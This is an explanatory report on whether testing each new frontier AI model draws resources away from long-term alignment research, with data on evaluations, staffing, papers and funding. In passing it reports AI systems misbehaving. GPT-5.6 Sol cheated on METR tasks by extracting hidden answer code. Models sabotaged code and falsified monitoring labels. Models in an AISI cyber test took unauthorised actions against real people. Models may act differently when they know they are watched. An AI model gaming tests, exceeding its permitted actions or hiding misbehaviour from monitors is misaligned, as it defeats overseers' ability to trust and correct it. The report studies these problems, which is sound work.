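# Does evaluating each new AI model crowd out foundational alignment research?

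## What is the worry, and what would show that it is true?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. Much of the field's work is scheduled around the releases of a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable ("frontier") models. Specialists test each new model and have to finish before its release or soon after. Other researchers work without a deadline on how to keep AI systems doing what people intend once those systems are much more capable than today's. The worry is that testing each new model uses people, money, computing power and attention that would otherwise go to this long-term research.

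Suppose a company tells an outside testing group that it will release its next model in ten days. The group has too few people who can tell a model that behaves well from one that behaves well only when it is being observed. A colleague could help because she is working on a related problem that she expects to take five years. The group's director asks her to join the testing until the release. The request is reasonable, and so is the next one a month later, when another company's model arrives.

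There is evidence that the people who test AI models are under pressure. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers described getting days instead of weeks with a model before its release, often through a single connection that they share with other testers and that limits how much they can run. Until recently, outside testers often worked on the final version of a model shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). But there is no evidence yet that colleagues are setting aside five-year research problems to help them.

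### Evaluation and alignment

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht calls these the model's capabilities, which matter most for misuse, and its propensities, which matter most when the model itself misbehaves. A capability evaluation might give a model software with a serious flaw and record whether the model finds and exploits it. A propensity evaluation might give the model an opportunity to do wrong and record what it does. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies from July 2026 in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified AI-monitoring labels.

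Developers need such tests because they do not program a language model's abilities directly. The model learns by predicting the next word of internet text, and researchers cannot easily foresee which tasks it will then be able to do, according to *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place in the days or weeks before release. An evaluator is any organisation or team that tests frontier models, inside or outside the company that built them.

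Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to aim at what people intend. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, this is difficult because a model can act as if it were pursuing a goal, and people find it hard to understand or control which goal. An evaluation may reveal that a model is misaligned, but it does not fix the misalignment.

Researchers disagree about how well aligned current models are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a forum post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) judged most current models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Paul Christiano, who heads ARC, says that modern systems are not aligned with human intent (*Returning to ARC*, 2026). Both expect trouble from more capable systems, and two kinds of research address that concern in different ways.

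Incremental alignment research is work on making current and upcoming models behave well, and on understanding why they do or do not. For example, researchers at Anthropic trained the company's Claude model to turn its numerical internal activity into readable text, so that people can look for dishonest reasoning in it. The method is useful on existing models, but it is an open question whether it would still work on a much more capable one.

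Foundational alignment research develops principles and methods meant to keep AI systems aligned at much higher capability. Its results are expected over years and are not tied to one model. ARC's programme is a good example because it starts from a weakness of evaluations. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million. An evaluator who tries *n* random inputs will see no catastrophe with probability (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which is about 99% for ten thousand inputs. If the model then handles a billion requests, it will fail on roughly a thousand of them.

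The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate that failure rate from the network itself, without waiting for a failure to occur. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan in which researchers would watch training and record structure as it forms in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They would feed this structure, along with a description of the inputs the model will receive, into a procedure that estimates the probability of catastrophe. Then they would train the model to lower that estimate. The plan relies on a conjecture, the matching sampling principle, that for any network design and any degree of precision, some estimator that works from the weights does at least as well as random sampling, averaged over random networks of that design.

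For one simple old design, the multilayer perceptron, ARC already has an algorithm that estimates the network's average output on random inputs with less computation than sampling needs. It starts with the known statistics of the inputs (their mean, their spread and finer details of their distribution) and works out the same statistics for each layer in turn. This is still very far from working on a frontier model. ARC's researchers do not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of using structure to improve estimates, and they do not expect to test their ideas about what a model should be aligned *to* for years. The programme does not depend on which models are released in the near term.

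Four kinds of body do most of this work:

- Company safety teams test their employer's models and also do alignment research, often in the same department.
- Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models from several companies, which decide for themselves whether to give access.
- Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test models on behalf of a state.
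- Theory groups, such as ARC, work on the mathematics and concepts of alignment and leave release testing to others.

### Small, too small, and made small by evaluations

People who discuss this subject often conflate three claims: that there is little foundational research, that there is too little, and that evaluations are the reason. Only the third is about crowding out, and a person can accept the first two without believing it.

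Foundational alignment research is small by any of the counts below, and much of the disagreement about its size is over what to count. *PSA*, a short June 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, disputes the impression that a large fraction of the field works on aligning superintelligent systems. The only examples it could name were ARC, a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. One reply put the number of people doing direct alignment work at a few hundred, by including research on today's models whose lessons will probably carry over. Another commenter asked why the post had counted Google DeepMind's work on debate, a training technique in which AI systems argue against each other, when debate does not scale indefinitely either. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that between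 one and ten full-time researchers work on ARC's kind of theory.

Whether it is *too* small is a value judgement, which *PSA* expressly avoids making. The commenter who counted a few hundred does make it, saying that machine learning researchers, policymakers and the effective altruism community (a movement that funds much AI safety work) all underrate foundational research, but also thinks it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental work does not help. Christiano also writes that the safety community undervalues work like ARC's, though neither he nor the commenter blames evaluations.

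The explanations people give mostly have nothing to do with deadlines. According to the same long reply, people invested in incremental work partly because they became interested in aligning slightly superhuman systems and solving the remaining problems along the way. Another commenter says incremental work looks more exciting as AI improves, because the problems of real models come to resemble the ones researchers feared all along. A third believes theory is in a slump because companies built very capable models without any theory of intelligence, which makes it hard to see where a theory of alignment would fit in. Some teams changed their minds about what to work on. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the leader of a team that studies the inner workings of models explains why it moved to problems it can test on today's systems. If these accounts are complete, foundational research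 would be about as small even if there were no evaluators.

They may not be complete. One example that influenced that team was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model knew it was being tested, a question that came up when Anthropic ran its misalignment evaluations. Researchers may be drawn into an evaluation because it raises an interesting problem or because their boss has a deadline, and it would be hard to tell which had happened from a list of publications.

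*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations crowd out efforts to pass *regulations*, not research. Commenters replied that evaluators had helped get existing laws passed, and that legislators find it easier to require testing when competent testers already exist. They see evaluation as a complement to regulation, meaning that it leads to more regulation instead of less. Both sides argue from incentives and examples, and neither shows people or money moving from one activity to the other. The claim that evaluations crowd out alignment research needs better evidence than either side gives here.

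### What crowding out requires

One activity crowds out another when it reduces it by taking people, money, computing power or attention the other would have had. For evaluations to do this to foundational research, both must depend on the same limited pool of resources, demand from model releases must draw on that pool, less foundational work must get done than otherwise would have been, and the loss must matter.

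The evidence that evaluation and foundational research draw on a shared pool comes from careers, budgets and organisation charts, and the two clearly share some people. Paul Christiano led alignment at OpenAI, then headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government evaluator, and now runs ARC (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). METR began as ARC's evaluations team. Apollo Research (2024) reported after its first year that it had one team building evaluations and another doing fundamental research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. But ARC also gives self-contained problems to academics who specialise in particular areas of mathematics or physics, few of whom would otherwise be evaluating models.

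Money may be easier to divert than people. A commenter on *What's the deal with evals* speculates that funders like evaluations because the work gives them a finished product to point to, whereas theory often yields nothing tangible. Grant records would be better evidence than this guess about motives. The shortage of computing power that constrains evaluators would also constrain foundational projects that have to train large models or study their internals. It would not affect much of ARC's theoretical work, because ARC can reject most candidate methods on paper without running them.

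Demand from releases is the easiest thing to document. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes growing discussion of having outside evaluators verify companies' promises to slow down and audit their compliance with safety policies, at a time when there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. But rising demand for evaluators does not by itself show that researchers are being drawn away from foundational work, because evaluators can hire new people with new money. Showing that would require evidence of who did the testing and what they stopped doing, such as staff time records, transfers between teams, and projects that were delayed in the weeks around a release.

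The fall in foundational work is the hardest part to establish, because it depends on how much of that work would have been done without the evaluations. A falling share proves little. If a field grows from 100 researchers to 400 while its foundational group grows from 20 to 40, the group's share drops from 20% to 10% even though its size doubles. Evaluations would still have crowded out foundational work if the group would have reached 60 without them. If it would have reached only 30, then evaluations increased foundational work by attracting people and money who later moved on to deeper questions. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, cut interpretability's share of its portfolio for winter 2025 and raised the shares of evaluations and of oversight and control. That change does not show how many people would have studied interpretability if evaluators had wanted fewer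 recruits. Better evidence would compare similar teams with more and less exposure to release work, or the same team before and after its exposure changed.

Whether the loss matters depends on how likely present methods are to fail, how likely foundational work is to supply a replacement, and what the evaluations achieved with the same resources. Christiano guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time. Counting some smaller benefits as well, he thinks ARC's next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. These are one person's estimates, and he is recruiting for ARC; he also joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, as he explains in *Personal statement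 on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). *ARC's research agenda*, a critical reading of the programme, finds the mathematics solid and the benefit to safety unclear. An evaluation that catches a dangerous model before release may justify delaying a good deal of theoretical work, so even a proven displacement could be a sensible trade.

AI safety alone will probably not supply all of this evidence. The field is young, and the staff records that would show who worked on what are mostly inside companies, whose employees know the most but also have reasons to see the matter their employer's way. Intelligence agencies have faced a similar problem for longer. They employ analysts for both current intelligence (reporting on the day's or week's events for officials who must act soon) and strategic intelligence (long-range analysis of a country, force or trend), and people have complained for decades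 that the daily work displaces the long-range work. Science funding offers measurements that the agencies cannot, because economists have compared what scientists produce under longer and shorter funding horizons, meaning the time a researcher has before somebody judges the results and can end the support. Evidence from these two fields can show how often urgent work displaces long-term work when both draw on the same resources, and how much long-term work is lost as a result, but it cannot establish that AI evaluators and alignment theorists draw on the same resources.

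## How much work does each new model create for evaluators?

GPT-5.6 Sol is the flagship of a family of models that OpenAI released in the summer of 2026. METR's evaluation of it produced three very different answers to the same question, and METR (2026) explained where each came from. Most of the difficulty arose after the model had finished its tasks, when METR had to decide which successes were genuine.

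### One evaluation, step by step

An outside evaluator first needs access to the model. OpenAI let METR run the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI also provided a setup guide for Codex, its coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks inside the company. Small differences in access affect what a test can show. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and could read its full reasoning, but it did not have the same access to the older models it used for comparison. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its safety testing, therefore advises caution about comparisons that rely on the reasoning.

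The evaluator then needs tasks. METR already had a suite of software tasks and knew roughly how long each one takes a skilled person. It uses them to estimate a model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Having a suite ready saves a great deal of work at release time. In a November 2024 review of its first year, AISI said that building its own test suites had taken thousands of hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person.

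Running the tasks once is not enough, because a model can look weaker than it is. To act on a computer, a model needs a harness, the software that passes it information and carries out its commands. A poor harness or too little computing power will limit what it can do. In 2026, AISI raised the usual limits on how much computing power an agent may use in a test. This changed the capability it measured, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound for the same reason. Evaluators could always try another prompt or a longer run, so in practice they stop when they reach the deadline.

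METR then checked the runs for cheating, by which it means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. A passing score was no longer enough, because someone had to establish how the model had passed. The estimate also depended on what METR did with the runs in which it had cheated:

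| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range where the suite is reliable |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The last of these intervals runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. It is this wide because METR discarded the cheating attempts, which left it with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Seven months earlier, METR had estimated the horizon of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

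METR did not consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion largely on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on its own testing.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and its report also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information.

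METR's report does not say how many days the evaluation took or how many people worked on it, though it does make clear that time was not the only limit. A few more days might have helped METR examine suspicious runs, but they would not have made the suite reliable for tasks much longer than those it contains. That would have required new tasks, which evaluators have to build between releases.

Three outside bodies besides METR tested this model. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risk, tested two pre-release versions and a railfree one. Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage and compared the model with several predecessors. AISI tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, whether monitors could catch it misbehaving and how well it performed on cyber tasks. OpenAI itself ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are ways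 of getting past a model's safeguards on many different requests. The search used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time, or about 80 years on a single chip.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, about seven per card, and found that 68% took place inside the companies. The count treats a quick automated test and a month of expert work as one evaluation each, so it cannot show how the labour is divided. But it suggests that much of any crowding out would happen in company safety teams, where it is hardest for outsiders to see.

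### A crowded calendar

Evaluators cannot space these jobs out. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. OpenAI had published the system card for GPT-5.6 eleven weeks earlier. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November.

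The same few outside evaluators appear in different developers' system cards, so companies that release models close together often want help from the same people. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that testing windows are short and access is limited because the arrangement is voluntary. Companies can refuse access, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side" and cannot easily demand more time.

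Some evaluators want to start testing models earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued that testing just before public release is too late because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. Testing throughout training might reduce the rush before a launch, but it would probably increase the total work.

More releases do not always lead each group to do more evaluations, however. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of its model evaluation reports, with nine for 2025 and only two for 2026 by 20 November. One of the two, on Claude Opus 5.5, is dated the day the model launched, but the list has no report on the GPT-6 models that OpenAI launched the same day. METR accepts no payment for this work, so it loses no fees by doing less of it, and it has come to prefer periodic assessments of whole companies.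 METR is a leading evaluator, and it cut back on testing individual models while the companies were speeding up, which is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that every new model takes up a fixed amount of researchers' time.

### Why tests wear out

Evaluators often cannot run the same tests on every model, which adds a lot of work. Tests saturate, meaning that models score so well that the results no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range AISI had built. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model tries to carry out an attack.

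A test can saturate well below a perfect score. OpenAI has a 60-question test of the practical knowledge involved in making biological weapons. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model than Sol, scored 84.1% on it after an adjustment for questions it declined to answer. This was slightly below the older GPT-5.5's score, and OpenAI suspects the difference is noise. The small number of questions supports that suspicion. If they are a random sample of all the questions OpenAI might have asked, the standard error of a score of 84% is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 60), or nearly 5 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about 9 points either way. That is too wide to detect a modest improvement between two models.

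Replacing a saturated test takes expert labour. For another of its biology tests, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves and to invent three realistic mistakes for each. Other experts reviewed the questions, and 12 more took the test to show how well people do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above OpenAI's warning threshold but below GPT-5.5, and OpenAI thinks this test may be saturated too.

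In cybersecurity, the materials for a test can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark that would use serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, not counting the work of building the test.

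A test is also less useful when the model recognises it, since the model may behave well only because it is being tested. Its score is then weak evidence of how it behaves with real users. OpenAI looks for reasoning about being tested in a model's chain of thought, and treats an affected test much like one whose questions leaked into the training data. On a set of evaluation tasks, it found more such reasoning in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. But in Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that its alignment might be under test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo could not tell whether the model was less aware of the tests or only wrote its suspicions down less often.

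Making the questions harder doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. The evaluator has to make the test look more like ordinary use, or study the model's reasoning and its record inside the company. METR expects this to matter more with time. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide its misbehaviour, and says a traditional pre-deployment evaluation could not determine whether it had. Finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems and much more work than running a set of tasks.

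### Governments want evaluations too

Until recently, companies largely decided how much outside testing to have. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary process for developers to share models with the US government 30 days before wider release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Later that month, before the process existed, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees this was "not our preferred long term model".

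By August, officials had a draft to show the companies. Fortune (2026) reported that participation would be voluntary and that the White House did not plan to publish the details. The review would cover only closed models, which their developers tightly control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Thirty days would be generous by the standards of the testers who spoke to Axios, but only the government would get that time, and independent evaluators would not benefit unless someone shared the access with them.

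One government's request can take work away from another's evaluators. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. AISI, which had the staff and tests and had typically tested models before release, may have had to wait.

Legislation and promises made under political pressure also create demand for evaluation. The European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself since August 2026 (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, 2026). *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) cites the EU's AI Act and recent laws in California, New York and Connecticut as reasons to expect evaluation to become a core part of AI governance. News From The States (2026) reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep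 AI from killing us all* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

An audit may require more than testing one model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should hold up even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. The lowest level resembles what evaluators do now, while the highest would require permanent staff at every company.

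### Are there enough evaluators?

There seems to be no reliable count of how many people do this work, so it is hard to say how large the shortage is. The signs of a shortage are indirect. Testing windows are short, the same few names recur in system cards, and the number of customers is rising. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with outside evaluators.

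Evaluators can still recruit. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, credits generous donors and strong interest from candidates for a round of hiring that included researchers from top PhD programmes. This hiring could crowd out foundational research, because some of those researchers might otherwise have joined a theory group like ARC. But others might have gone to a company to make models more capable, or left AI altogether. METR does not say what alternatives they turned down.

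No evaluator appears to have published how its staff divide their time between testing new models and other research, so any estimate of the share spent on release testing is a guess. METR's progress report lists the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, a risk report covering four companies, an open-source release of its testing platform, several research notes and a survey on the automation of AI research, but it doesn't give hours for any of them. OpenAI's system card gives the GPU time for its jailbreak search but no comparable figure for staff time.

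### The UK institute's pause

In one public case, an evaluator did reassign staff. In July 2026, AISI discovered that models in one of its cyber tests had taken unauthorised actions against real people unconnected to the test. AISI (2026) reported that the actions caused no real-world harm but still considered the incident serious. It disclosed the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations.

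Before restarting its evaluations, AISI tightened controls on internet access, set up live monitoring of tests and reassessed how it designs them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation activity could resume. It says "multiple AISI teams" worked on the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency.

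So a problem with one kind of test occupied several teams for up to two months. Whether this crowded out foundational alignment research depends largely on which teams they were. AISI's summary does not name them, though AISI files the announcement under engineering. The work may have delayed foundational research if the teams included people who study alignment, but if they were mainly engineers and cyber testers, it displaced other evaluation. AISI did not stop testing altogether, since its Red Team published a new evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, before the pause had fully ended.

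The incident also led to some alignment research. On 23 October, AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model responsible for the worst of the behaviour, had acted as it did, and Anthropic did its own analysis. This is incremental work on an existing model, and without AISI's test, nobody would have had that behaviour to study.

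## How are people, papers and money divided in AI safety?

Evaluators do not publish how their staff divide their time, but there is public data on how the field as a whole divides its people, papers and money. Evaluation looks much bigger in some sources than in others, partly because so much of it happens inside companies. Foundational research is a small part of every count of people or papers.

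### How many people work on alignment?

Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett published *PSA* on 12 June 2026 under the title "Almost nobody is working on alignment". They later changed the title to say that almost nobody is *directly* working on *superintelligent* alignment, and added a note calling the original unnecessarily provocative. They wrote the post quickly, prompted by a single conversation.

Nguyen and Barnett's count is low because they exclude work they consider indirect. This includes capability evaluations, risk assessments, policy, demonstrations and control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned). They are less sure about research into how misalignment arises, and think perhaps part of it should count.

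Paul Christiano apparently wrote the long reply that counted a few hundred people. Another commenter attributes the argument to him. A comment defending ARC in the same thread also quotes what its writer said ten years earlier, and the words match a passage that Christiano quotes as his own in *Returning to ARC*. If he did write the reply, then it and that post both give his opinion, so they are not independent evidence that people undervalue foundational work.

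Christiano's few hundred include people who study how models generalise from their training, people who work on interpretability, and people who do behavioural red teaming, a kind of evaluation that tries to provoke a model into misbehaving. In *Returning to ARC* he also lists better evaluations among the ways to detect misalignment, and treats detecting misalignment as one of the three main branches of alignment research. So an evaluator who tests models for deception could be included in his count but not in Nguyen and Barnett's. Their totals could therefore be very different even if they agreed on what every researcher does.

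Other commenters on *PSA* divided the research differently. One distinguished methods that should work for an AI of any capability from methods that only have to work for the earliest superintelligent systems, which might then help to align their successors. The second kind may be much easier to develop, and more of today's research could plausibly contribute to it. Another proposed the term "meta-alignment" for work that should help someone solve the alignment problem later but includes no plan for solving it. That commenter would put most of the work at Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit known for its work on control, in this category.

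A further comment offers a possible reason for counting so narrowly. What works on current models may reveal little about superintelligent ones, and people trying to align current models will tend to choose methods that work only because those models are weak. The commenter was unsure how far to believe this, but if true, it would be another explanation that does not involve evaluators.

### The 2025 headcount

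Counting staff by organisation avoids some of this argument, though it is crude. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 67 active organisations doing technical AI safety work, with the equivalent of 604 full-time staff. Adding up its entries by category gives this division:

| Category | Staff | Share | Largest organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% | Google DeepMind, Apart Research |
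| Interpretability | 122 | 20% | Anthropic, Goodfire |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% | AISI (50), METR (31), Apollo Research (19) |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% | OpenAI, several university groups |
| Agent foundations and alignment theory | 12 | 2% | Dovetail Research (5), ARC (4) |
| Everything else | 98 | 16% | David Krueger's group at Cambridge |

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of how an idealised agent would reason, make decisions and pursue goals. Agent foundations and ARC's theory work are the closest match to foundational research in the table, and about eight people work on evaluation for each person working in these two areas. Including the few others who might belong, such as the three people working on value learning, would not change the ratio much.

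The figures for individual organisations are rough. The compiler looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what the post describes as an intuitive guess. The table lists 30 people on Google DeepMind's safety team, but one commenter thought there were more than 40. The count also leaves out people who work on safety only part of the time and university safety researchers who don't belong to a self-described safety group.

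The table puts each organisation in only one category, which is a more serious problem for this report's question. All 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers appear under interpretability and all 15 of OpenAI's under language models, so the table shows no evaluators at either company. Yet companies run about two-thirds of the evaluations they cite in their system cards. The table also counts all staff at AISI and Apollo Research under evaluations, although both organisations do other research too.

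The 2025 table may also undercount safety staff at the companies. It lists 90 people across Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner seats 300 or more, over three times the table's total.

These headcounts also don't separate senior staff from junior, so a new graduate counts the same as a researcher with ten years' experience. Fellowships that train people for AI safety research will probably produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, several times the number of technical jobs in the 2025 table. The field is short of senior people who can supervise them. When an evaluator hires an experienced researcher, a theory group may therefore lose more than one person's work, because that researcher could also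 have trained several newcomers. If evaluations crowd out foundational work by drawing researchers away from it, this probably happens at the senior level.

### What do researchers publish?

Papers get round the problem of the single category, because each paper has its own subject even if the author's employer works on many. A count from July 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. It then assigned each of these to one of 17 categories, including the following:

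| Category | What the work does | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Studies what goes on inside a model | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | Trains a model to behave as intended | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | Makes models resist inputs designed to fool them | 298 | 13% |
| Red teaming | Attacks models to find out how they fail | 286 | 12% |
| Scalable oversight | Helps people supervise work they cannot easily check | 164 | 7% |
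| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Tests whether a model can do serious harm | 55 | 2.4% |
| Agent foundations | Studies idealised agents mathematically | 27 | 1.2% |

Dangerous-capability evaluations account for one safety paper in 42. At first sight, that share is too small for evaluations to have taken over the field or displaced much other research.

But most evaluations never become conference papers. Companies publish their results in system cards when they launch models, and METR puts its reports on its website. Conferences take months to review a paper and want a new method or finding, so an evaluator who has applied an existing test to a new model has little reason to submit one. The system cards discussed earlier cited more than nine times as many evaluations as there were evaluation papers at the three conferences. This shows that results mostly appear outside conferences, though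 it doesn't measure effort.

The share also depends on which categories are counted. Adding red teaming to dangerous-capability evaluations raises it from 2.4% to about 15%. The higher figure is probably too high, since many red-teaming papers present new attacks and have little to do with assessing a particular model.

Foundational research is just as hard to pick out. Christiano says in *Returning to ARC* that the more ambitious kind of interpretability, which aims at explanations good enough to train a model against, is quite similar to ARC's programme. Some of the 657 interpretability papers may therefore be foundational, but it will often be impossible to tell which from the title and abstract. Some scalable oversight work may also qualify. Counting every oversight paper along with agent foundations would bring the foundational share to 8%, which is generous because much of the oversight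 work concerns current models.

Paper counts may also miss early theoretical work altogether. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) tries to include early-stage ideas but says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning subjects on which people can already write a paper. A theorist who spends three years working out how to state a problem will not appear in a conference count. Some practical work is undercounted too, so a low number of papers is weak evidence that few people work on a subject. The classification found only nine papers on control, although Redwood Research alone had about ten staff in the 2025 headcount.

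*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of close to 4,000 papers, compared with 2,319 at the three conferences since 2020, which suggests how much the conferences leave out. The search began with about 350 papers and collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude then read the 3,000 or so that it confidently judged to be about AI safety, and more were added later. The database includes many papers that no conference accepted, but it favours subjects close to the original 350 and still has few blog posts. The former trader who compiled it thinks most of the papers are not substantive and that academics write them largely to advance their careers. If so, the number of papers on a subject is an even weaker measure of how much serious work it gets.

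The trend matters more than the total for the crowding-out claim. The three conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019, 48 in 2022 and 370 in 2024. In 2026 they had accepted 999 before NeurIPS, the last of the three, took place. Adversarial robustness was the largest category until interpretability overtook it in 2023. Dangerous-capability evaluations and work on deception and monitoring both grew from almost nothing.

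This growth would have reduced agent foundations' share even if its output had stayed the same. Agent foundations had 27 papers over eight years, or three to four a year, so it would be hard to tell a decline from chance in yearly counts. About 95% of the safety papers date from 2023 or later, so the shares in the table describe the field since ChatGPT and are little guide to the field before evaluators became important.

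Most authors also seem to be people whom evaluators would not normally ask for help. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text (16%) did. The method misses perhaps one link in ten, but even so, most of the recent growth comes from outside specialist safety organisations. A university group that studies robustness will not usually drop its work because OpenAI is about to release a model, though an evaluator could still hire its students when they graduate.

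### Where does the money go?

The largest known grants favor alignment research over evaluation, while the headcount gives the opposite impression. METR received $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding initiative. The Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research led by AISI, has £27 million (about $36 million), and Resolution, a newer alignment effort, has $160 million. Together, the two alignment efforts have more than eleven times the amount of METR's grant, though some of their money may go to incremental work.

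Philanthropists pay for only part of evaluation, so their grants don't show that funders prefer foundational research by eleven to one. The British government pays for AISI's testing, and companies pay for their own, usually without publishing what it costs. OpenAI's jailbreak search, which was one kind of test on one family of models, would cost about $1.4 million in GPU time at an assumed $2 an hour, or a twelfth of METR's grant. A fair comparison would need the companies' budgets for staff and computing.

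The sums are also commitments, and they may cover different numbers of years. If a foundational researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing power and support, Resolution's $160 million would pay for 320 years of work. The 12 people listed under agent foundations and alignment theory in the 2025 headcount would need more than 26 years to spend it. Large grants can only increase foundational research quickly if there are people to hire, so the supply of researchers may now be a tighter limit than money. In that case, competition with evaluators for experienced staff would matter more, and competition for grants would matter less.

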